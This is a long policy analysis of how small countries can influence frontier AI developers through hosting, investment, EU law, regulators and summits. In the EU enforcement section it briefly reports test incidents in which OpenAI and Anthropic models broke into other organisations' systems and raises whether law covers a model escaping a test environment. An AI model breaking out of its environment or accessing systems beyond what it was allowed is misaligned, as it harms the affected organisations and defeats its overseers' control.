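The buildings for the first 200 megawatts are finished, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. At full size, the wider campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The campus also faces a security risk. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and it later threatened the OpenAI site. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data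 centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UAE has since decided to replace the single campus with smaller, hardened sites. A host in a safer region avoids most of this risk, although an Estonian government would have to consider the threat from Russia.

### What a 200-megawatt site is worth in a negotiation

Suppose a small country offers a developer a 200-megawatt site. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, ran about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on slightly more power than that in December 2025. The site would cost $6 billion at the rate reported for the UAE's one-gigawatt project, which is $30 billion. Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of $50–60 billion per gigawatt would put it at $10–12 billion. A cloud company would normally pay for the chips and other computing equipment, which account for 70–80% of the total.

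The host's largest contribution is electricity. At full load the site would use:

200 megawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 1.75 terawatt-hours a year

That is about 1% of Norway's electricity production, 9% of Iceland's, and more than a fifth of what Estonia consumes. The Icelandic or Estonian government would have to explain to voters why a foreign company should get that much electricity.

To the developer, the site is much less important. OpenAI said it had about 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025. The later figures in this table are assumptions, with 2026 based on Epoch AI's expectation that OpenAI's compute budget would triple:

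| Date | OpenAI's capacity | Share of a 200-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 10.5% |
| End of 2026, if capacity triples | 5.7 gigawatts | 3.5% |
| End of 2028, if it then doubles each year | 22.8 gigawatts | 0.9% |

A site approved today would probably open around the end of 2028, so the last row is the relevant one. Single contracts already cover more capacity than the whole site would have. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic leased more than 300 megawatts from a competitor, SpaceX's AI arm, according to IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026).

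A host's bargaining weight depends less on its share of capacity than on how much worse off the developer would be with its next-best site. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a six-month delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American site $353 million. The offer of a 200-megawatt site is therefore worth roughly $700 million if every other host would take six months longer, but almost nothing if another host can deliver on the same date. There are plenty of other hosts. OpenAI recently took capacity in Malaysia, according to DealStreetAsia's *Nvidia-backed Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre capacity*.

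Even a small advantage could be enough for a host to secure a modest concession. Being one month faster is worth about $120 million to the developer, probably far more than it would cost to give a testing institute early access. Equal access for the host's market should also cost the developer little, because it wants to sell there anyway. It would be a mistake for the host to use its advantage to get a few dozen jobs and a visit from the chief executive instead.

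The host could threaten to switch the site off once it is running, which would cost the owner nearly $400 million in revenue a month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or bloc that could credibly take even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI compute offline would have something like the power of an oil exporter in OPEC. They also cite an estimate that AI data centres will draw more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The 200-megawatt site would be at most 0.2% of that, and a country would need at least a gigawatt to reach 1%. The host could also make the threat only once, because nobody would build there again.

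### Buying a share of the developers

Some small countries are better placed to invest money than to supply electricity for data centres. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world at around $2 trillion, owns on average about 1.5% of every listed company, including a little over 1% of Nvidia. It can't normally buy unlisted companies, so it could not invest directly in OpenAI or Anthropic while they were private. Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 with the American investor Coatue. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. In November 2026, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a further OpenAI round of $20–30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

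These are enormous investments that buy small stakes. If a developer is worth $1 trillion and one fund provides a whole round of $25 billion, it ends up with:

$25 billion ÷ ($1,000 billion + $25 billion) ≈ 2.4%

A 2.4% stake may carry less than 2.4% of the votes. At Alphabet and Meta, special shares give the founders a majority of the votes. Anthropic's plan to go public leaves ordinary shareholders with almost no control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). A trust elects most of the board, and one share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else. Nvidia gives every share one vote, so Norway's fund has slightly more than 1% of the votes there.

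There is little evidence of funds using their votes to influence AI safety. Norway's fund has published expectations for how boards should manage AI, and in 2024 it backed a shareholder proposal that Apple, which isn't a frontier developer, report on its use of AI. The proposal failed with 37.5% of the vote. No Gulf or Singaporean fund is publicly known to have changed a developer's safety practice. These funds may have raised the subject in private, but a fund whose mandate is to earn returns has little reason to press a developer to delay a release.

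Selling shares in protest is difficult. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the ethical exclusions of the country's sovereign wealth fund while it reviewed the rules, partly because the rules might have forced the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies. The fund had become too dependent on those companies to make a very credible threat to sell.

An investor has more influence before it pays. A fund that leads a private round helps negotiate the terms, and could ask for regular safety reports or early access for its country's testing institute. An investor who buys a listed company's shares on the stock exchange pays the previous owner, so the developer gets no money and owes nothing in return. Developers also try to raise money without giving investors influence. In a 2025 memo to staff, which Wired published, Amodei argued for taking Gulf money as a purely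 financial investment. If a round has more willing investors than it needs, a fund that insists on safety terms can lose its place to another.

### Davidson's plan: support the US, with China as the alternative

Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, expects American companies to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and fears that the United States could then dominate every other country economically and militarily. But Davidson argues that the United States needs its allies' help to beat China, so they should provide it and demand continued access to frontier AI in return.

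In the first stage of the plan, middle powers gain as much bargaining power as they can. They host data centres, adopt AI widely so that cutting them off would be expensive, invest in developers, and support American foreign policy. They also build a relationship with China. If the United States refuses them access, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Much later they might demand kill switches, which would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

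The second stage is a backup in which middle powers would demand that superintelligence be designed to refuse to help the United States crush them. Davidson admits that this could look insane to Americans, because a binding promise would mean permanently giving up military and political power to AI. The promise would also be very hard to verify.

The threat to turn to China is the weakest part of Davidson's plan for a small country. Davidson is writing about the UK, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the threat depends on having goods that China badly wants. Iceland has none to redirect. Estonia depends on the United States for its defence against Russia, so its threat to change sides would not be credible. Chinese developers also already publish many of their models as open weights, which a country can use without an alliance. Chatham House recommends that many middle powers deliberately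 align with either the United States or China instead of spreading their resources over several partnerships. That advice fits the first half of Davidson's plan but not the threat meant to make it work.

Davidson also lists risks to everyone else. With more strong powers, there could be more wars and faster races to build dangerous technology, and biological weapons might be harder to control. Alerting governments to superintelligence could also speed up its development. In the plan's favour, several independent powers would protect the world against political failure in the United States and could press both leaders to slow down.

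A small country can host data centres, adopt AI and invest in it, as Davidson's plan proposes, without threatening anyone. It can also join Davidson's call for more openness about the instructions that govern AI models in the US government, and for military AI that obeys international law. Unlike most of the plan, these requests concern how developers build models, but a small country would have very little to offer or withhold when making them.

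### Leicht's case for importing

Leicht's reasons for importing frontier AI apply even without superintelligence. Companies with weaker models may lose customers to foreign rivals, governments may be overwhelmed by machine-written filings and complaints, and attackers will use the best tools they can steal. Open-weight models usually trail the frontier, and their developers could stop publishing them. Ordinary subscriptions let young companies set the terms, and these companies often change their prices and products. Leicht therefore wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with developers that would cover the state's own use and set guarantees for private contracts.

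These agreements would have to deal with three dangers. A supplier might raise its prices, a risk a country can limit by keeping its software able to switch between models. It might also ration supply when compute is scarce, and countries can't stockpile AI as they do oil, but using data centres in several countries helps. The most serious danger is a complete cut-off. Leicht accepts that no country can fully protect itself against this at a reasonable cost. He suggests secure domestic computing for national security, with a weaker model from a company in a close ally, such as France's Mistral, in reserve.

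This is sensible advice, but having several suppliers helps less than it seems to. Contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google protect a country well if one of them raises its prices, but offer little protection against an order from Washington to all three. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that states without their own frontier models or the hardware to train them must choose between dependency and weakness. Leicht partly agrees. He said in the interview that only having its own frontier model would give a country certainty, and that small countries would have to build one jointly. He still prefers imports because he doubts that governments would pay for a joint model.

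Another objection is that the best models may not be worth the effort. ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business tasks at a fraction of the price, and that governments should above all plan how to leave a supplier. The value of frontier access depends on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and cheap or open ones. This gap is probably small for summarising documents and large for finding security flaws before an attacker does. A small country could buy guaranteed frontier access for its cyber defence and a few demanding industries, and use cheaper models in most of its offices.

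### What the host still cannot decide

American export rules still apply to chips in foreign data centres. The UAE needed Washington's agreement before it could fill its data centres, and any host will need new chips every three to six years as the old ones become obsolete. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A host therefore can't freely offer its spare capacity to Alibaba or DeepSeek if an American customer leaves. This further weakens Davidson's alternative, and it matters most to a country like Singapore that deals with both the US and China.

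The owner of a data centre can't move the building once it is finished, which gives the host country some power over a company that has already spent billions. The government can tax the site, inspect it and set security rules for it. But most of the money is in the chips, which the owner can ship elsewhere if the US government agrees. The substations and power lines would stay behind, and if the host paid for them, it would bear the loss. Before the grid work starts, the host should ask for a long lease or a deposit that covers the cost of the work.

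Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect countries that provide the infrastructure to have "a substantial say" in which safety evaluations developers must carry out. That may be true of a large bloc, but if a small host demanded a new safety test, the developer would probably train its models somewhere like Texas and use the local site only to answer customers' questions. If the host banned a model from the site, the developer could run it in another country, such as Malaysia.

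A country that hosts a data centre has its best chance of influence if it asks for something that the site makes easier. It could require strong protection for any model weights stored there, and outside checks that the protection works. It could also offer the data centre as a test site for verification equipment, since the owner, the inspectors and the host's engineers would all be on hand. If the equipment worked, a developer or the US government might adopt it elsewhere, which would give the country influence beyond access to a model.

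## Setting rules for AI built abroad

A country that hosts a data centre can set conditions for it. Any country can also make laws for companies that want to sell to its people, even if those companies have no premises there. Such laws have occasionally made a frontier developer change its product or hold it back. In most of these cases the law applied across the EU's market of 450 million people, so this approach is more promising for EU members such as Estonia and Ireland than for non-members such as Iceland and Singapore.

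### How a law reaches a foreign developer

The most direct way to set rules for AI built abroad is to set conditions for entering the market. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does this for general-purpose AI models. Developers' duties begin when they place a model on the EU market, as EUbusiness explains, so it doesn't matter where they trained it. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Switzerland's Apertus falls just below that line. Developers above it must address risks of large-scale harm, such as help with chemical weapons or loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Legally, these duties are a condition of sale rather than a rule about development, but Leicht points out that the difference disappears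 if a developer can't make a separate product for the market.

A local subsidiary gives officials someone to question and premises to search. In December 2025, EU officials made an unannounced inspection in Ireland in a case against the Chinese online shop Temu (law firm Sorainen, 2026). Foreign developers without an EU office need a representative there. According to Mätzler, whose own firm acts as such a representative, the AI Office assumed in its first requests for information under the AI Act that these developers had appointed one (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

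Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI. Under Japan's 2026 procurement guideline, which Schwab and colleagues describe, suppliers of generative AI fill in check sheets, and the system must be verified before release and after a major update. The guideline binds only companies that sell to the government, and the government of a country of five million people buys much less than Japan's.

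A country may not need an AI law. Data protection authorities can act if a developer trains on personal data, and consumer agencies can act if a chatbot misleads people. A bank that ignores the UAE central bank's AI guidance risks losing its licence, so it has a strong reason to pass the requirements on to its suppliers. After Chile's consumer agency issued a recommendation, chatbots on Chilean companies' websites began to identify themselves as AI, but developers did not change how they built AI systems.

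### When a developer complies, adapts or leaves

Suppose a country passes a rule that the developer's current model doesn't meet. The developer can pay one of three costs:

- V, the yearly profit it would lose by leaving the market
- L, the yearly cost of a separate version for that market
- G, the yearly cost of making the change everywhere

It will choose the smallest. The country therefore influences the model that everyone else uses only if G < L and G < V.

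If the developer earns $10 a year per inhabitant, V is $50 million for a market of five million and $4.5 billion for the EU. The costs in this table are invented too:

| Rule | L | G | Market of 5 million | EU market of 450 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File documents about the model | $2 million | $10 million | Files them locally | Files them locally |
| Block certain images | $20 million | $200 million | Ships a local version | Ships a local version |
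| Remove a dangerous ability during training | $1 billion | $300 million | Leaves | Changes the model everywhere |

For the last rule, the country would need 30 million people before the developer would change its model rather than leave. A small country can get documents and filters, but probably not a different model unless the change is very cheap.

The developer could also stay and ignore the rule. Under the AI Act, the EU can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion. If complying costs $300 million, breaking the rule is cheaper as long as the chance of a maximum fine stays below 20%. A small country can write the same percentage into its own law, but a company with no assets there would leave rather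 than pay a fine far larger than the market is worth.

The inequality leaves out precedent. A developer might withdraw from a small country's market to discourage larger countries from copying the rule, or comply quickly to avoid a public dispute.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

Schwab and colleagues' August 2026 study is the most detailed record of what governments outside the United States and China have tried. It covers the EU and nineteen countries and territories, including Peru, Kenya and Japan. Four of the nineteen (Singapore, Switzerland, Israel and the UAE) have roughly five to eleven million people each.

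Five researchers searched official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They divided each law, guideline, strategy or bill into provisions, usually one per section, and kept those in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who had to act, how firm the wording was and whether the document was binding. They recorded 101 documents, 382 provisions and 205 cases where a full search of an area found nothing.

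Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, although the figure in the conclusion is fifteen because it excludes sub-national units such as Dubai. Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) were in binding law. The EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of those, and ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions.

Six of the 136 provisions on evaluating models were binding. South Korea may be an exception to the paper's finding that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, because the paper's detailed results count an article of the country's AI law as such a requirement. Even including South Korea, only two of the twenty jurisdictions have this requirement, and neither is a small country acting alone.

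The number of provisions measures how much governments have written, not how strict the rules are. A section with one severe duty counts the same as a section with one suggestion. Britain has 44 provisions, 12 of them binding, but none of those 12 imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Japan has no binding law in the sample, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies read ministry guidance as "obey". The study also took its four areas partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. Because the study records texts and not behaviour, it doesn't show whether any developer acted differently.

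The small countries made different choices. Singapore has published 13 documents, including detailed but voluntary test methods. Israel has only three, but one of them uses financial companies' existing duty to report suspected money laundering, so officials already receive and read the reports. Switzerland has one, which an expert reviewer attributed to Switzerland's reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU. This approach requires almost nothing of Switzerland, but it has no vote on the rules it relies on.

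### The Brussels effect when only the paperwork differs

The Brussels effect is the tendency of EU rules to spread abroad because companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. The GDPR is the usual example. To comply, companies rebuilt their systems for storing data and recording consent, and then had little reason to keep weaker ones for other countries.

Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether AI developers will follow EU rules worldwide. Christoph argued in 2026 that a developer can sell the same model everywhere while giving European customers the full documentation and everyone else the minimum. Keeping two sets of documents is cheap because the expensive part, training the model, is already done. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the EU's safety measures apply to the model itself, so customising it for each market would cost more than following the EU standard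 worldwide.

Both can be right, because they describe different rows of the table above. But documents sometimes spread to other countries too. Developers have to publish a summary of their training data, for which the Commission has provided a form (IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*), and a researcher in Chile can read the summary as easily as one in Malta. A safety test also affects other markets if it reveals a flaw that the developer would be embarrassed to leave unfixed there.

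A rule about what a model produces can lead a company to change its product worldwide or only where the rule applies. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, made large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and British and Californian authorities opened investigations. Musk's social network X then stopped Grok's account there from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This restriction applied to all users worldwide, but X blocked some other images only where they were illegal. Because so many governments were involved, no single one can take credit for the result.

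Even a market of 450 million people doesn't guarantee compliance. The licences for several of Meta's Llama models that handle images exclude people and companies based in the EU, which Meta blamed on unpredictable European regulation. For a free model that earns little directly, V may be small even in a huge market.

### The Code of Practice and its first enforcement

The AI Act sets broad duties for frontier developers, so the EU had independent experts write a more detailed Code of Practice. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and by August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral had signed, while xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta had refused. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed.

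Signatories of the Code promise to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The Code is one of only two documents in Schwab and colleagues' sample that call for human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

These are adopted procedures, the third of the four levels of influence. Evidence of changed decisions about models is much weaker. The Commission reports that it held technical talks with developers to improve how they assess and reduce risks, but it doesn't name any practice that changed. Several American signatories had safety frameworks before the Code existed.

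The Code is detailed but has limited legal force. Developers may use it to show that they comply with the Act, but only an official technical standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for these models. In 2026 the EU also removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid. Companies that haven't signed the Code must still obey the Act, but they can choose how.

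Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines. On 24 August, it sent its first formal questions to more than 30 companies (Global Relay, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*). A Commission spokesman said in September that the office could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

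The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. It isn't clear whether the AI Act applies to a model that escapes from a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the duties begin only when a developer sells a model in Europe, they may not cover an earlier accident in a Californian laboratory. Every rule based on market entry has this weakness, and a small country's rule would too.

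The AI Office also has few staff. Its model evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff supervising these models by 2030. The publicly known steps so far are requests for information, not fines or recalls. Nothing has yet tested Leicht's prediction that the EU would back down under American pressure.

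### How a small member gains weight in Brussels

Most EU laws need the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, and those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. Estonia has 0.3% of the population but is 3.7% of the states, so its vote counts for about twelve times more in the tally of states than in the tally of population. Its vote is still rarely decisive, and small members usually gain more influence by helping to draft laws than by voting on them.

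The presidency of the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate laws, rotates every six months. The country that holds it chairs the meetings and writes the compromise texts. In November 2021 Slovenia, a country of two million people, introduced the first article on general-purpose AI into the draft AI Act. It proposed that such systems should not fall under the law merely because they were general-purpose. France took over the presidency in January 2022 and within months proposed duties for these systems. A small country can therefore use the presidency to add a subject to the negotiations, but the next country to hold it can reverse the position it took.

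Cyprus, with about a million people, chaired the Council of the EU in the first half of 2026 while the EU negotiated the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its technology laws. The package delayed rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Ireland has chaired the Council since July.

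Expertise can give people as much influence over the rules as an official position. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the drafting of the Code in September 2024, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*. Most could only comment on drafts, while a small group of chairs and vice-chairs wrote them. The group included Marietje Schaake from the Netherlands and Matthias Samwald from Austria. They served as independent experts, not national delegates, so a government can't count on such people to follow its instructions, but it can fund the research that gets them invited.

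Governments can also lend staff to the Commission at their own expense. Two good model testers would enlarge the 36-person evaluation unit by more than 5% and cost perhaps $500,000 a year, at the rate assumed earlier for a national institute. They would have to work for the EU rather than their home country, but few other uses of the money would put a small country's people so close to an authority that can order a frontier developer to change a model.

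At home, an EU member state can have its AI supervision ready on time. According to 高, only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, which office would be their contact point for market supervision. National market supervision authorities oversee many uses of AI, but not frontier models.

### Regulators in Dublin and Rome

Ireland has influence because many technology companies, including Google, Meta, X and OpenAI, have their European headquarters there. Under the GDPR, the data protection authority in the country where a company has its main EU office leads EU-wide cases about that company. The authority of a country of about five million people therefore supervises how these companies use the data of 450 million people across the EU.

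In the summer of 2024, users noticed that X was training Grok on their public posts by default. The Irish Data Protection Commission asked the High Court in Dublin to stop this. Within days, on 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of posts that EU users had written between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made that promise permanent. The commission had also delayed Google's chatbot Bard in 2023. Google launched it in the EU that July, two months later than in most other countries, with clearer information and more user controls.

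In both cases a developer changed a decision about its AI, so Ireland reached the highest level of influence. The effects were modest. X gave up less than three months of European posts, and Google launched Bard slightly later. The commission was enforcing privacy law, so neither case made the models less able to do dangerous things.

In March 2023 OpenAI had no main office in the EU, so any member state's data protection authority could act against it. At the end of that month, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later with an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form that let people across the EU object to the use of their data in training. A year later OpenAI had made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, and Ireland's authority took over the lead role in overseeing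 it.

Italy has nearly 60 million people, but an order from Estonia might well have worked too, because the changes were cheap and OpenAI had to worry that other authorities would follow. A small country's regulator has its best chance when the service is new, the remedy is inexpensive and a shared law lets neighbouring countries copy the order.

Ireland won't gain the same power from the AI Act, because the AI Office in Brussels enforces the rules for general-purpose models directly. Hosting headquarters also creates a conflict of interest. A few American companies pay a large part of Ireland's corporate tax, and critics have long accused its data protection authority of acting too slowly against them.

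### What a country outside the EU can do

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt most of the EU's market rules through the European Economic Area. They can send experts to early discussions of those rules but have no vote. Switzerland, Singapore and New Zealand are free to write their own rules, but their markets are too small to get AI developers to make expensive changes.

Small countries outside the EU can ask developers for the same things the EU does. A developer that has already written a safety report for the EU can send a copy to the Swiss government with almost no extra work. The government would know more about the models Swiss hospitals use, although the request wouldn't change how the developer builds them. If the EU later backed down under American pressure, the few countries that had copied its rule would still get some of the paperwork, but developers would no longer risk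 losing a large market if they didn't comply.

A country can also collect evidence for a more powerful authority. Schwab and colleagues suggest keeping a national database of serious AI incidents, sorted by the Code's types of harm, and sharing it with the AI Office. Suppose a hospital in Iceland discovers that a model gives dangerous instructions in Icelandic. The Icelandic government can't force an American developer to fix that, but the AI Office could ask questions, test the model and order a correction. But Iceland would depend on the AI Office to decide which of its reports to pursue.

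### American retaliation since 2025

The US government treats many foreign technology rules and taxes as attacks on American companies. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs in response to them. Several disputes followed that year:

| Date in 2025 | Foreign measure | American pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | New Zealand's planned tax on digital services | The general threat of tariffs | New Zealand dropped the bill and said it preferred a global agreement |
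| June | Canada's digital services tax | Trump broke off trade talks | Canada dropped the tax two days later, and talks resumed |
| September | EU competition fine of €2.95 billion for Google | Trump threatened a trade investigation | The EU kept the fine, and Google appealed |
| December | EU fine of €120 million for X under its online content law | The US barred five people from entry, including a former EU commissioner | The EU kept the law |

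The pressure increased in 2026. In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new digital taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July American lawmakers asked him to investigate the EU's competition and content rules for online platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Days later Trump announced an investigation over fines on American technology companies, which could lead to tariffs under Section 301, a US law against unfair trade practices (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). In November the US trade representative proposed tariffs on 14 economies, but these came from a separate investigation into excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026), so they are not evidence of retaliation against technology rules.

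The EU nevertheless began enforcing the AI Act's model rules on schedule, barely a week after Trump's announcement. Some national measures have also survived. Britain kept its digital services tax in its May 2025 trade deal with the United States. Austria, with nine million people, introduced a tax on online advertising in 2020 and was still collecting it in 2025. The US had prepared tariffs in response to the Austrian tax in 2021 but suspended them.

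Retaliation doesn't always succeed, but a small country outside the EU has reason to fear it. If it exports $10 billion of goods a year to the United States, an extra 10% tariff costs $1 billion. If its exporters absorb half of that, they lose $500 million, ten times the developer's $50 million profit in the earlier example. An EU member has some protection because the EU negotiates trade as a bloc, although Trump threatened individual members in June.

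Most of these disputes were about taxes and large fines, which take money from American companies. A request for a copy of a safety report costs them very little and would be an unlikely reason for a tariff. A small country that wants to regulate frontier AI is probably safest adopting rules like this and leaving the expensive demands to the EU.

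## Convening governments, companies and scientists

A country too small to impose rules on frontier developers can still bring more powerful parties together and help them agree. This convening power is the ability to arrange a meeting that would not otherwise have happened, and to shape its agenda and any text it produces. Singapore and Switzerland rely on it heavily in their AI diplomacy. International AI meetings since 2023 have produced many statements and a few procedures that developers adopted.

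### What a host controls

Suppose a country of five million people invites six frontier developers to discuss how they report accidents with AI agents. The host can invite heads of safety, who can work out technical details, or chief executives, who can commit their companies but will expect press coverage. It also sets the agenda, so it can leave out copyright and jobs. If its officials write the first draft of any joint statement, much of it will probably survive, because guests tend to amend only the sentences they dislike. The chair decides when to take a break, whom to speak to privately and when to declare agreement. Afterwards, the host can ask each guest what they have done or choose not to follow up.

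Convening helps most when everyone would gain from an agreement but nobody wants to propose it first. It cannot make a developer act against its interests.

Rivals may prefer a small host because it can't dominate them. China could see attending a summit in Washington as accepting American leadership, and the United States would have the same worry about a summit in Beijing. A small host usually has no frontier developer of its own to favour, and it would lose its usefulness to both sides if either caught it cheating. In 2023 the Netherlands held a summit on military AI in The Hague, where both the United States and China endorsed the closing call for responsible use, but neither endorsed the result of the third summit in the series, which Spain hosted in 2026.

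Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, explains brokers' influence by how hard AI is to understand from outside. Even developers can't fully explain why a large model behaves as it does, and companies and governments keep much of what they do know secret. The United States and China therefore can't verify each other's abilities or promises. They have to rely on procedures such as audits and certificates, which gives influence to countries that both consider competent and trustworthy. Tran calls them "technological swing states" and studies three:

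- South Korea delays its commitments. For a time it won exemptions from American chip controls for its companies' factories in China.
- India changes what a debate is about. At the G20 summit in 2023 it moved the discussion of AI towards economic development.
- Singapore works with different partners on different tasks, and can withdraw from most of these arrangements at little cost.

Singapore is the only small country among the case studies, and Tran attributes part of its influence to submarine cables and data centres that few others have. South Korea's exemptions are the most concrete gain in the paper, but they came from its position in the chip industry rather than convening. Tran also doesn't claim that a central position leads directly to influence. The theory makes it plausible that a trusted small country can broker an agreement on AI, but the case studies don't show such a country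 changing a decision about a frontier model.

### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

Governments have held four large AI summits, none of them in a small country:

| Summit | Main results | Highest level of influence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU warn of possible catastrophic harm. Several developers agree that governments may test models before release. | An adopted procedure |
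| AI Seoul Summit, South Korea, May 2024 | Companies promise to publish safety frameworks. | An adopted procedure |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the UK refuse. | Agreed words |
| AI Impact Summit, Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries endorse a voluntary declaration. Developers promise to share usage statistics and test models in more languages. | Agreed words so far |

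The Bletchley summit owed much to British advantages. The UK had close ties to the United States and was setting up a well-funded institute where developers could send their models for testing. Before the summit, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) cites the documents that Meta and OpenAI prepared. Some companies had already made similar promises to the US government in July 2023, so the summit probably served mainly to add detail and publicity to existing promises.

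As the summits grew, their subject widened from safety to nearly everything that AI might affect. This made them more attractive to countries mainly concerned with jobs or access to AI, but it also left less time for the few decisions that frontier developers could have made there.

### Did the Seoul commitments change anything?

Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models, define thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and publish a framework explaining this before the Paris summit. The strongest promise, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds.

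Twelve companies published frameworks. The dates help to show how many of them would have done so anyway:

| Companies | When they first published | Would they have done so without Seoul? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Between September 2023 and May 2024, before the summit | Yes, although Google DeepMind published four days before it and may have chosen the date for that reason |
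| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (a draft) | February 2025, around the Paris summit | Probably not by then, since all four published close to the deadline |
| Five others, including South Korea's Naver | After the summit, at various times | Unclear |
| Eight others, including the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI | Not by November 2025 | They broke the promise |

The Seoul commitments therefore seem to have most affected large companies that were slower than the leaders to write down their policies. Even that effect may have been temporary, because California and the EU have since made similar documents part of their rules, and several of these companies would have had to publish something by 2026 anyway. But lawmakers found it easier to require frameworks because many companies already had them. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the commitments.

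*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave all twelve frameworks low scores on 65 weighted criteria that draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Many commitments were so vague that outsiders couldn't predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

A company's safety framework can change how it releases a model. In May 2025, Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its framework's threshold for help with biological weapons. But Anthropic had adopted that framework eight months before the Seoul summit. The summit got companies to adopt frameworks, but there is no clear public case of the summit changing a decision about a model.

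A small host country could copy the method South Korea and the UK used, which was to collect promises from named signatories and make them due by the next public meeting. This costs almost nothing. South Korea and the UK did not appoint anyone to check the promises afterwards, so researchers and charities did that work.

### A common account of the evidence

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and full editions came out before the Paris and Delhi summits. The report doesn't recommend policies, so governments that disagree about policy can support it more easily.

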